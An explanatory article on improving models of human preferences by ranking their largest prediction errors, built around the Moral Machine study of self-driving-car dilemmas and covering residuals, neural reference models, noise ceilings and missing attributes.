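# Improving a model of human preferences by studying its largest errors

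## Models of choice and what their errors are

A choice model is a formula that predicts how often people will take one option over another. Psychologists and economists use these models partly to forecast behaviour and partly to find out what people care about when they decide. Every model leaves something out, and one way to find it is to list the choices the model predicts worst, look for a property they share, add that property to the formula, re-estimate it, and repeat with the new largest errors.

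The most complete record of improving a model of human preferences by studying its largest errors is *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which *PNAS* published in 2020. The three Princeton researchers corrected a simple model of moral judgement in four rounds, using about fifteen million choices about self-driving cars. Their work requires some technical background, which a much smaller example is enough to introduce.

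### A choice model in miniature

Suppose 100 people choose between two flats, and then between two other flats. Each of these choice problems is an item. In item 1, both flats are on quiet roads, and 80 people choose the cheaper one. In item 2, the cheaper flat is on a busy road, and only 40 choose it.

A choice model describes the flats by their attributes, the properties that the formula may use, such as rent, size, noise and distance to a station. An attribute can describe a single option, as noise does, or compare the two options in a pair, as cheapness does. Each attribute has a weight, a number that determines how much the attribute raises or lowers an option's value. An option's value is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The simplest model of the flats has one attribute, cheapness, which equals 1 for the cheaper flat of a pair and 0 for the more expensive one.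 If the weight on cheapness is $w$, then in both items the cheaper flat has value $w$ and the other has value 0.

People do not all take the option with the higher value, so the model needs a step that leads from values to probabilities. The usual step is the logistic rule:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of options A and B, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P(A)$ is the probability that a person picks A. $P(A)$ depends only on the difference between the two values. It is 50% when the values are equal, 73% when A's value is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. It keeps rising as the difference grows but never reaches 100%.

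The rule comes from work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959 and the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973. McFadden also justified it by showing that the logistic rule follows if individuals' values vary around a common value according to a particular lopsided, bell-shaped distribution. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths recount this argument in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a forerunner to their main study. If individuals' values do vary this way, a prediction of 60% can mean that 60 people in 100 consistently prefer the cheaper flat. It could also mean that everyone wavers and chooses it six times in ten. Pooled answers cannot distinguish the two, so a claim about what "people" prefer that rests on such a model could mean either.

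The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the flats example, the model has to give the cheaper flat the same probability $p$ in both items, because its formula contains only cheapness, which does not distinguish the two items. Out of 200 choices, 120 went to the cheaper flat and 80 to the more expensive one. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is $p^{120}(1-p)^{80}$, a number so small that statisticians work with its logarithm. The logarithm is −138.6 when $p$ is 0.5, peaks at −134.6 when $p$ is exactly 0.6, and falls to −139.1 when $p$ is 0.7. By the logistic rule, $w$ is then the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. With dozens of attributes, a computer has to search for the peak.

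A model's close fit to the choices used to set its weights is weak evidence that the model is good, because the weights may have adapted to chance patterns in those choices. Analysts therefore leave some choices, called held-out data, out of the fitting and score the model on them afterwards. *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis* (Behrens, 1997) explains that facts used to build a hypothesis could not have refuted it. This matters even more when analysts search for a model's errors and then revise the model to fix them.

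### The residual of an item

The residual of an item is the share of people who chose an option minus the share that the model predicts. For the flats:

| Item | Cheaper flat | Dearer flat | Observed share taking the cheaper | Predicted share | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet road | quiet road | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 2 | busy road | quiet road | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

A residual is positive when people choose the option more often than the model predicts, and negative when they choose it less often. The sign therefore depends on which option the table counts. If it had counted choices of the more expensive flat, the two residuals would have swapped places.

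No choice of $w$ would remove these errors. A larger weight would bring the prediction for item 1 closer to 0.80 but push the prediction for item 2 further from 0.40. The handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes finding a good form for a model's function from finding good estimates of its coefficients. Maximum likelihood only estimates the coefficients. The flats model has the wrong form because it has no term for noise, so its residuals stay large even after the best possible fit.

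The two residuals also cancel, and this is no accident of the numbers. At the maximum-likelihood weights, the following holds for every attribute in a logistic model:

$$\sum_j n_j\, x_j\,(s_j - p_j) = 0$$

In this sum, $n_j$ is the number of people who answered item $j$, $x_j$ is the difference between the two options on the attribute, $s_j$ is the observed share and $p_j$ is the predicted share. For the flats, the equation is $100(0.80-p) + 100(0.40-p) = 0$, which again gives $p = 0.60$. The weighted errors therefore always sum to zero for each attribute already in the model. Someone who averaged the residuals over both items would get zero and might conclude that the model was fine. The errors are informative only when examined item by item, or in groups of items that share a feature the model leaves out, such as a busy road.

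Calculating residuals of this kind requires choices from several people per item, because a single choice can't show whether a prediction of 60% is right or wrong. Agrawal and colleagues describe two dilemmas, each put to 100 people, in which 90 people save the left side in the first and 60 do so in the second. A model that predicts a majority for the left in both is right about which side wins, but it may still be far off about the size of the first majority. They want a model to predict the size as well.

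A share also depends partly on chance. If the true probability were 60%, the share among 100 people would typically differ from it by about 5 percentage points, so a residual of 20 points is four times the typical difference and very probably not due to chance. With ten people, the typical difference is about 15 points, so the same residual could easily be due to chance.

### Where the practice comes from

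Agrawal and colleagues credit the method of refining a model through its errors to a 1962 article on model-building by the statisticians George Box and William Hunter, and to later writers who took up the idea. Box was interested in scientific method generally, in which a researcher designs an experiment, collects data, formulates a model, criticises it, and uses the criticism to shape the next attempt.

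John Tukey, also at Princeton, came to the same habit through practical data analysis. His 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* compared the work to a detective's, and its central equation was "data = fit + residuals". In a set of lectures from 1993 with the same main title, Tukey explains the thinking behind that equation. Every fit is incomplete, and the analyst describes the structure in the data one layer at a time, with each description calling for further inquiry and, with luck, further fitting. Hoaglin (2003), in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*, counts residuals among four themes that run through the approach, along with resistance to stray values, changes of scale, and displays that bring out the unexpected.

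In his lectures, Tukey was willing to notice patterns that arose by chance as well as patterns that persist, and he left it to a separate, confirmatory stage to tell them apart. Behrens compares exploration to seeking an indictment and confirmation to seeking a conviction. The same division applies to choice models. A researcher can form hypotheses by reading through a list of large residuals, but each hypothesis still has to be tested on other data.

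*Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) describes the version closest to current practice, which it calls "Box's loop" and presents as an attempt to revive Box's ideas for modern computing. The analyst formulates a simple model, computes what it implies given the data, and checks where it succeeds and fails. If the model is good enough for the purpose, the analyst uses it; otherwise, the analyst revises it and repeats the cycle. Blei's models are all probabilistic, whereas Tukey's book used no probability. A choice model is also probabilistic, and it predicts a share, while Tukey's fits would typically predict a measurement.

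### Fifteen million moral choices

The data for the main case come from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and showed visitors a self-driving car about to have an unavoidable accident. Visitors decided whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

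Each group in the main version of the game had one to five members, drawn from twenty types of character, including a man, a woman, a girl, a pregnant woman, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were drawn from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

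This design has a great advantage over ordinary records of behaviour for studying residuals, because the researchers know everything about a dilemma that the visitor could see. Any attribute missing from the model must therefore be a function of known facts about the two groups, the car and the crossing signal. When people choose between real flats, the missing attribute could be something nobody recorded, such as the smell in the stairwell. One drawback is that visitors selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies prefer. The dilemmas also left out all uncertainty about who the characters were and whether they would die.

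Agrawal and colleagues kept only the dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, which gave them 15,226,477 choices. An item in their study is one such dilemma, and the options are to save the group on the left or the one on the right.

Their starting model, which they call Hybrid, gives each side the value

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{20} u_i\, l_i + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2$$

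The sum runs over the twenty types of character, where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the weight of each one. The earlier model used only whether a type was present, so two girls counted the same as one. The last two terms represent principles that concern the situation more than the victims. One applies to a side if the car must swerve to save it, based on the old finding from trolley problems that people resist intervening to redirect harm. The other applies if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. Each $f$ is 1 when its principle applies and 0 when it does not, and the $\lambda$ beside it is the weight of that principle. The model therefore has 22 weights, twenty for characters and two for principles. The logistic rule then turns the values of the two sides into a probability, as with the flats.

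The Hybrid model combines two models named after theories in moral philosophy. The Utilitarian model uses only the character weights, so only the outcome counts. The Deontological model uses only the two principles, which are rules about acts that count regardless of the outcome.

In one of the paper's example dilemmas, a car is heading for a girl, an old woman and a dog, all crossing illegally. It can swerve and instead kill an infant, a woman and a dog, all crossing legally. The first group's value is the sum of the weights for a girl, an old woman and a dog, plus a weight for having to swerve and a weight for crossing illegally, both of which the researchers expected to be negative. The second group's value is the sum of the weights for an infant, a woman and a dog. When one value is subtracted from the other, the dogs cancel, leaving the weights for the four people and the two fixed weights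 for swerving and crossing illegally.

Those amounts are fixed, so the formula subtracts as much for an illegal crossing by a child as for one by an executive, and a girl adds the same value whether the other side holds an old man or a cat. If people's judgements about one feature depend on another, Hybrid cannot represent this dependence, and the mismatch must appear in the residuals.

Alongside Hybrid, the researchers trained a neural network, which is far more flexible. It takes 42 numbers: twenty counts for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the side the car is on and one for the crossing signal. One signal input is enough because when one side is crossing legally, the other is crossing illegally, and when there is no signal, neither side has one. The inputs pass through three layers of 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces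 any negative result with zero, which lets later layers respond to combinations of features. The network can assign different values to a girl on the left and a girl on the right.

The network has more than three thousand adjustable numbers, compared with Hybrid's 22, and nobody can read a moral principle off them. They are still set by the same criterion as before, because the researchers trained the network to minimise cross-entropy, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. They wanted the network as a reference model for estimating how much in the choices is predictable at all.

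The researchers split the data by dilemma, holding out about a fifth for testing, so that no dilemma was used for both fitting and testing. Some dilemmas had far more answers than others, so to keep the two sets comparable, the researchers sorted the dilemmas by number of answers and divided them into groups of five. From each group, they randomly assigned four dilemmas to the fitting set and one to the test set. Each dilemma then has three numbers: the share of people who made a given choice, the share that Hybrid predicts, and the share that the network predicts.

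## Which errors to rank: gaps from the data and gaps from a flexible model

A researcher can measure the choice model's error on each dilemma in two ways. The raw residual is the observed share minus the choice model's prediction, as in the flats example. The smoothed residual is the neural network's prediction minus the choice model's, and the recorded choices affect it only through the network's training. Agrawal and colleagues argue that researchers with a large dataset should examine the smoothed residuals rather than the raw ones. With either kind, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which errors count as large.

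### Putting errors in order

Suppose the survey about flats has two more items, and the model still predicts that 60% will take the cheaper flat in each. Only ten people answered item 3, and nine of them took the cheaper flat. For item 4, 2,500 people answered, and 65% of them took the cheaper flat.

| Item | Answers | Observed share | Residual | Standard error | Pearson residual | Deviance | Log-likelihood gap per answer |
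|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.049 | +4.1 | 18.3 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.049 | −4.1 | 16.2 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.155 | +1.9 | 4.5 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.010 | +5.1 | 26.5 | 0.005 |

Ranking the items by the size of the residual puts item 3 first and item 4 last. The standard error measures how much a share typically varies by chance. If the model's prediction $p$ is right and $n$ people answer independently, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.049 for items 1 and 2. Dividing the residual by the standard error gives the Pearson residual, which puts item 4 first and item 3 last. When a model is right, a Pearson residual exceeds 2 in absolute value only about one time in twenty, so chance could explain the error on item 3 but almost certainly doesn't explain the error on item 4.

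Item 4 is still not the better place to look for a missing attribute, because the model is off by 5 points there and fixing that would improve the predictions very little. No choice model is exactly right, so with enough answers every item gets a large Pearson residual, and the ranking starts to reflect how many people saw each item.

Deviance measures the same kind of surprise through the likelihood. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of an item's answers under a perfect prediction of the observed share $s$ and their log-likelihood under the model:

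$$D = 2n\left[s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}\right]$$

The square root of the deviance is usually close to the Pearson residual (4.3 against 4.1 for item 1), but the two differ more for rare choices. If the model predicts 1% and five people in 100 make the choice, the Pearson residual is 4.0 but the square root of the deviance is only 2.9. The Pearson residual is too high here because it relies on a symmetrical bell curve to approximate a lopsided distribution.

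Dividing the deviance by $2n$ gives the average gap in log-likelihood per answer, which no longer grows with the number of answers. For the flats, this restores the order by size. The measure is more useful when a reference model replaces the observed share, because it then works on single answers. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. Participants judged 96 pairs of fictitious products from four experts' ratings, and the choice model was fitted to each participant separately, so there was no observed share to compare with. The reference model was Centaur, which was trained on data from many psychology experiments. For each recorded answer, the researchers subtracted the log of the choice model's probability from the log of Centaur's, and kept the answers where the difference was at least 0.05. A difference of 0.05 means that Centaur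 gave the person's answer a probability about 5% higher, in relative terms, than the choice model did.

Selecting answers one by one can hide disagreement between people. Suppose a reference model predicts that 78% of people will take the cheaper flat in item 1. The answers of the 80 people who took it each have a gap of +0.26 and pass the threshold. The other 20 answers each have a gap of −0.60 and drop out. The resulting list contains only answers that the reference model rated more likely, so item 1 looks unanimous. Averaging the gap over all 100 answers avoids this and gives 0.09.

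Agrawal and colleagues ranked errors by size alone, but for the raw residuals they required at least 100 answers per item. This is a reasonable compromise. The minimum excludes cases like item 3, because the standard error with 100 answers cannot exceed 5 points, and ranking by size doesn't promote an item simply for having many answers.

### The argument for a reference model

Let $t$ be the true share for an item, the one an unlimited number of respondents would produce. The observed share is $s$, the choice model predicts $p$ and the reference model predicts $q$. The choice model's true error is $d = t - p$, and the noise is $\varepsilon = s - t$. A raw residual is then $s - p = d + \varepsilon$. Squaring it and averaging over items, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average, gives

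$$\mathbb{E}[(s-p)^2] = \mathbb{E}[d^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d\,\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \mathbb{E}[d^2] + \sigma^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the sampling noise from who happened to answer is unrelated to whether the model was too high or too low. That leaves the squared true error plus the noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the true errors average zero and are typically about 5 points, raw residuals correlate with them at about 0.98 when each item has 2,500 answers, 0.7 with 100, and 0.3 with ten.

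For the smoothed residual, let $e = q - t$ be the reference model's own error. Then $q - p = d + e$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-p)^2] = \mathbb{E}[d^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d\,e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

This time the middle term can stay, because two models may go wrong on the same items. Agrawal and colleagues compare the two expansions and conclude that the smoothed residuals correlate better with the true errors whenever

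$$2\,\mathbb{E}[d\,e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] < \sigma^2$$

Set out in steps, their case runs as follows.

1. A raw residual is the choice model's true error plus noise.
2. Researchers read only the top of the list, and the more items there are, the larger the most extreme noise among them.
3. The top of a long list of raw residuals therefore mostly reflects noise.
4. A flexible model's error shrinks as it learns from more data, and with enough data it falls below the noise in the shares.
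5. From then on the smoothed residuals follow the true errors more closely, so researchers should rank those.

Step 3 depends on how a dataset grows. Adding items with few answers each will fill the top of the list with gaps caused by chance. Adding more answers per item will have the opposite effect, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The derivation uses the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ for every item, but in the Moral Machine some dilemmas have one answer and others have more than ten thousand.

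The authors tested the argument on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They sampled points from the curve $3x(x-2)^2(x+2)^2(x+1)$ between −2.5 and 2.5 and added random noise. A simple linear model stood in for the choice model, and a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units was the reference. In ten simulations at each dataset size, the smoothed residuals tracked the true ones better than the raw residuals did once the network's average error had dropped below the noise. This supports step 4 and, for this case, step 5. But a linear model and a flexible network are unlikely to make the same mistakes about a wavy curve, so the simulation hardly tests what happens when they do.

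### A reference model that shares the error

If the reference model makes the same predictions as the choice model, its error is $e = -d$, and the left side of the inequality becomes $-2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] + \mathbb{E}[d^2] = -\mathbb{E}[d^2]$. This is negative whenever the choice model has any error, so it is below any noise variance and the inequality holds, even though every smoothed residual is zero. In the flats example, a network that also predicted 60% for both of the original items would satisfy the condition but would not reveal the busy road, which the raw residuals of +20 and −20 points would clearly indicate.

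The inequality can also fail when the smoothed residuals have the signs and relative sizes needed to rank the errors correctly. Suppose the true shares for items 1 and 2 are 0.80 and 0.40, and a reference model overshoots to 0.90 and 0.30. The smoothed residuals are then +0.30 and −0.30, as needed, but the left side of the inequality is 0.05, about twenty times the noise variance with 100 answers. So the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. It compares the overall sizes of two sets of residuals, and a set can be small because the reference model is accurate or because it repeats the choice model's mistakes.

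What repairs the argument is an assumption about the reference model's errors. If they are unrelated to the choice model's, the middle term disappears, the condition reduces to $\mathbb{E}[e^2] < \sigma^2$, and the conclusion follows. Without that assumption, the reference model has to be better still. Treating all the errors as averaging zero, the correlation between smoothed residuals and true errors can be as low as $\sqrt{1 - \mathbb{E}[e^2]/\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$ when the reference is more accurate than the choice model. The smoothed residuals are then sure to beat the raw ones if

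$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] < \frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]\,\sigma^2}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]+\sigma^2}$$

If the choice model's true errors and the noise are both typically 5 points, the reference model's errors have to be below about 3.5 points. An exact copy of the choice model never meets this condition.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in practice when a dataset is large enough. Their working rule was to trust the network once it outperformed the choice model on held-out dilemmas. The network did worse than the choice models on small samples, but their performance barely changed as the data grew, and it eventually overtook them, predicting 76.8% of held-out choices correctly against Hybrid's 75.6%. If one model has a lower squared error than another on the same held-out data, its true errors are smaller on average, because noise adds equally to both models' scores. The rule therefore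 excludes a network that exactly copies the choice model. It doesn't compare the network's error with the noise or show whether the two models make similar errors.

They also checked the network's calibration, meaning whether about 30% of people make a choice when the network predicts 30%. A line fitted through predicted and observed shares, with each dilemma weighted by its number of answers, had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001. This is excellent calibration, but the flats model is also perfectly calibrated on items 1 and 2, even though it leaves out the busy road.

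Choices between gambles show more clearly how much data a network needs. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) studied them in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. On a prediction contest with 90 problems, a network given only the gambles' payoffs and probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0739, against 0.0099 for BEAST, a psychological theory of such choices. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 27 and 10 percentage points. Residuals measured from that network would have mostly reflected its own mistakes. The researchers then collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 new problems, where their best network had a mean squared error of 0.0091. Only 16 people on average saw each problem, so part of the remaining error is probably noise in the measured share of people choosing each gamble.

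For small datasets, Bourgin and colleagues first trained the network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems, then adjusted it on real choices. This reduced the error on the contest to 0.0053, a large gain in predictive accuracy. But such a network would be a doubtful reference for finding BEAST's faults, which was not what they built it for. It starts as a near copy of BEAST and presumably stays close to it where human data are sparse, so the gap between them could be small there even if BEAST is wrong. Smoothed residuals have the same problem, because they also shrink towards zero where data are sparse.

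### The dilemma with 649 answers

Agrawal and colleagues give the Hybrid model's five largest raw residuals as their main evidence that such residuals mislead. The table shows the share of people who chose to kill the group on the left. The last two columns, calculated here from the published shares, express the gaps in standard errors.

| Answers | Observed | Choice model | Network | Raw residual | Standard errors from choice model | Standard errors from network |
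|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 649 | 0.994 | 0.115 | 0.168 | +0.879 | 70 | 56 |
| 924 | 0.051 | 0.591 | 0.258 | −0.540 | 33 | 14 |
| 2,671 | 0.292 | 0.760 | 0.346 | −0.468 | 57 | 6 |
| 146 | 0.274 | 0.736 | 0.349 | −0.462 | 13 | 2 |
| 2,589 | 0.287 | 0.741 | 0.338 | −0.454 | 53 | 5 |

In the top-ranked dilemma, the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 answers let the car kill the four humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas with the same kinds of human in the car's path, only dogs and cats on the other side, equal numbers on both sides, no crossing signal and at least fifty answers. In these, between 11.3% and 25.5% of answers let the car kill the humans. The researchers concluded that the data for the top-ranked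 dilemma are noisy and that nobody should fault the choice model for not matching them.

Their advice is sound, but the noise in their derivation cannot explain what went wrong here. That noise comes from chance in which respondents were sampled, and even the most extreme of a million items would rarely be off by much more than five standard errors because of it. The observed share here is 56 standard errors from the network's prediction and 43 from the highest share among the similar dilemmas.

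The standard errors assume independent answers, but Awad and colleagues let visitors play as many sessions as they liked, so the 649 answers may come from fewer than 649 people. Even so, the 649 answers would have to carry only about as much information as two independent ones to reduce 56 standard errors to an unremarkable 3.

The dilemma at the top of the list also has something like a hundred times as many answers as the design should have produced, and nearly all of them are the same. The site's published rules for generating dilemmas imply that this exact combination, with no signal and the car heading for the humans, should have received fewer than ten of the 15.2 million answers. The same calculation is fairly close elsewhere. For one criminal against one dog, it gives about 13,000 answers over all lanes and signals, and the dataset has 16,117.

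Too many answers and almost no disagreement suggest a fault in the records or a cause that nobody recorded. One visitor or script might have submitted the same dilemma repeatedly, or the site might have served it in a fixed form for a time. A mix-up of "saved" and "killed" would not fully explain the 99.4% share, since reversing the shares from the similar dilemmas gives only 75% to 89%. Other items in the supplementary lists look similar. One has 1,124 answers and an observed share of 0.000, where the network predicted 0.442. Another has 187 answers and a listed share of 0.001, which is impossible because the smallest nonzero share, one answer out of 187, is about 0.005.

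The original records could probably settle the matter. Besides the choices, the column guide in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) lists a user number derived from the browser's fingerprint, a session number, the country, the type of device and the position of the dilemma in the session. Counting the distinct users behind the 649 answers would be a quick first check. Agrawal and colleagues give no cause beyond noise, and no later explanation seems to have appeared.

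The 924-answer dilemma raises the same doubt, but less strongly. An old woman and a pregnant woman are crossing illegally in front of the car, and a dog and a cat are crossing legally on the other side. Only 5.1% of answers were to kill the women, while in twelve similar dilemmas the share ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%. The network's prediction of 25.8% fits the similar dilemmas better than the data do, but it is 14 standard errors from the data, which is again far too much for sampling noise. In the remaining three rows, the network is within 8 points of the data, and both show that the choice model is badly wrong. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain any of the five rows, although it is the problem the derivation is meant to solve.

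The smoothed residuals did help, because a network with a few thousand parameters, fitted to millions of answers, cannot fit the peculiarities of a single dilemma, including faulty records. The derivation leaves out this reason. The five largest smoothed residuals are all between 0.41 and 0.43, and in each case the data lie within 8 points of the network's prediction. These five dilemmas share a feature that suggested the first new attribute. However, smoothing would also remove from the list any real preference that people show in only one dilemma.

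Whether the observed share or the network's prediction is the better estimate of an item's true share depends on how many answers the item has. With ten answers, even a mediocre network is likely to be closer. With 2,500, sampling noise is about 1 point, and the network's error may well be larger. A researcher could average the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its expected squared error, but this only works on records that someone has already checked for faults. In the 649-answer dilemma, the average would put most of its weight on the data and send the dilemma back to the top of the list. Large disagreements between the network and the data on items with many answers are a good way to find the records to check.

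### How much anyone could predict

Whether the remaining errors are worth trying to fix depends on how accurate a model could possibly be. Suppose 80% of people would take the cheaper flat in item 1 and 40% would in item 2. The best guess about any one person is the majority's choice, which is right 80% of the time in item 1 and 60% in item 2. If both items have the same number of answers, no formula that uses only information about the flats can be expected to exceed 70% accuracy on new people.

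The true shares are unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues used the observed ones to calculate what they call an empirical upper bound. They predicted each answer using the majority answer for that dilemma in the same data, which gave an accuracy of 80.4%. As they point out, this is the only figure in their comparison that was not calculated on held-out data. Each answer helps determine the majority that is then used to predict it, which raises the accuracy, especially when an item has few answers. If people truly split 50–50 on an item, the majority answer is right for 54% of the sample on average when there are 100 answers, 62% when there are ten, 75% when there are two and 100% when there is only one.

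Many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas received few answers. The one random dilemma in each session came from about 14 billion combinations of characters, so most of these dilemmas probably appear once. If four-fifths of them did, and their true ceiling was around 77%, counting them as perfectly predictable would raise the overall bound by about 1.4 of the 3.6 points between the network and the lookup table. The contrast between more and fewer characters adds to the problem, because it has more than a million combinations before lanes and signals multiply them, and only about 2.3 million of the answers would come from it. The network scored 76.8% on held-out dilemmas, so at least that much is achievable. The true ceiling lies between that score and the lookup table's, so the 3.6-point gap overstates the room for improvement by an unknown amount.

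A better approach is to calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the ceiling, as neuroscientists do when they ask how well any model could predict brain recordings. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the usual method. Comparing each person with the average of the whole group gives an estimate that is too high, because the average includes that person. Comparing them with the average of everyone else gives an estimate that is too low, because it uses less data. For choices, the second comparison means predicting each answer from the other answers to the same item. For an item with two answers and a true share of 80%, the lookup table is right 84% of the time on average, and predicting each answer from the other is right 68% of the time. The true ceiling is 80%, between the two estimates. With 100 answers, the two estimates are nearly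 always the same. Items with a single answer have to be left out because there is no other answer to predict from, so the range applies only to items with at least two answers.

A model that predicts shares needs a ceiling on its correlation with the observed shares. The usual approach is to split each item's answers at random into two halves, work out the share in each half, and correlate the halves across items. If that correlation is $r$, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach with the full-sample shares is about

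$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The fraction corrects for each half having only half the data. If $r$ is 0.80, the ceiling is 0.94. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimator with several others and finds that the existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. One alternative estimates the noise from the spread across repeated measurements. Its estimate of the ceiling is too low when the repetitions differ systematically, as they do when each comes from a different person, for example in a survey where the same people answer every item. Maier and colleagues also mention a common mistake, treating $r$ itself as the highest possible correlation when it is a limit on the share of variance explained. In the example above, this mistake would make a model with a correlation of 0.80 seem to have no room for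 improvement.

Researchers sometimes use a good reference model's score as the ceiling, but it only shows that predictions at least that good are possible. Binz and colleagues describe their revised choice models as predicting at the noise ceiling, and they give Centaur's score as the comparison. Their measure combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better. Centaur scored 72.5 and their best choice model scored 71.73, so the ceiling on performance was at least slightly higher than Centaur's score implied.

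Every ceiling also depends on what the model knows about the respondent. If a 60–40 split comes from firm preferences that differ between people, a model that sees only the flats can't exceed 60% accuracy, while one that also knows the person could in principle be right every time. But people are not perfectly consistent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with questions repeated in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. If those changes are departures from a person's usual answer, even a model that knew everyone's usual answers would be right only about 82 to 90% of the time on such questions.

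## From a group of large errors to a missing attribute

A ranked list of errors shows where a choice model fails, but a researcher still has to work out why. The usual diagnosis, a missing attribute, covers four different faults that can produce equally large errors but need different repairs.

### Four faults behind the same error

Suppose the survey about flats had not recorded which roads were busy. Items 1 and 2 would then have identical descriptions, and no formula based on those descriptions could predict 80% for one and 40% for the other. According to *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020), choice data typically lack some facts about the options and the people choosing, which is why the standard theory adds a random term to each option's value.

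In other cases the data include the input, but the formula has no term for it or for how it combines with other inputs. In the flats model, the simplest example, the survey recorded the roads but the formula didn't include them. If noise bothered people only in flats with thin windows, a formula with separate weights for noise and double glazing would fail more subtly, because it would subtract the same amount for a busy road in every flat. Trying every combination is rarely practical. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 three-way combinations in the Moral Machine data.

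A formula can also have the right inputs but the wrong functional form. If the flats model gave the same value to every £100 off the rent, it would mispredict choices when people care a lot about the first £100 and little about the fifth. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) used simulated predictions to look for such faults in a published model of which vehicle people choose. The revised model let the effect of price differ between price ranges and added combinations of attributes, but the log-likelihood of held-out choices rose only from −741.2 to −739.7.

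A new attribute, such as "rent above £1,000", can capture a bend in the effect of price, but it cannot correct a fault in the logistic rule itself. If one respondent in ten clicks at random, no share can exceed 95%, yet the rule predicts 98% once the values differ by 4, and no property of the flats explains the gap. Agrawal and colleagues assumed the logistic rule throughout and left the search for a better form to later work.

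Finally, the pooled answers may come from people who want different things. Suppose everyone gives cheapness a weight of 2, but half of them ignore busy roads while the other half give a busy road a weight of −6. Then 88% take the cheaper flat when both roads are quiet, 45% when only the cheaper flat is on a busy road, and 94% when only the more expensive one is. A model with one weight for cheapness and one for busy roads, fitted to the first two percentages, predicts 98.5% for the third. A researcher could correct that error by adding a special attribute for expensive flats on busy roads, and the predictions would improve even though nobody in the group has the preference it describes.

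Economists often handle such differences with a mixed logit, which *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes as treating some weights as draws from a distribution that the analyst specifies. However, in tests on simulated choices, *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020) found that when a formula lacked some combinations of attributes, letting weights vary at random improved its fit but did not make the predicted choices more accurate. The random variation made up for part of what was missing. An analyst could easily have concluded that people disagreed when the formula was incomplete.

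*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is absent from the data, including unrecorded facts and differences between people. It proves that standard preference learning combines answers across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. When a group is divided, the fitted values therefore depend on a voting rule that the analyst may not know they are using.

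### What a reference model can reveal

A flexible reference model can learn combinations of inputs and curved relationships that a simple formula leaves out. If it has the same inputs as the choice model, a gap between their predictions suggests that the choice model's formula cannot express some combination or has the wrong functional form. This applies to the Moral Machine network, whose 42 inputs describe the same facts as Hybrid's.

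Smoothed residuals can't reveal the effect of an unrecorded input. If the data didn't include the roads, a network could do no better than predict 60% for items 1 and 2, as the choice model does. Only the raw residuals could then show the errors, and only if the survey kept the two items separate. So if an item with many answers has a large raw residual but a small smoothed one, that is a reason to look for an unrecorded input as well as a faulty record.

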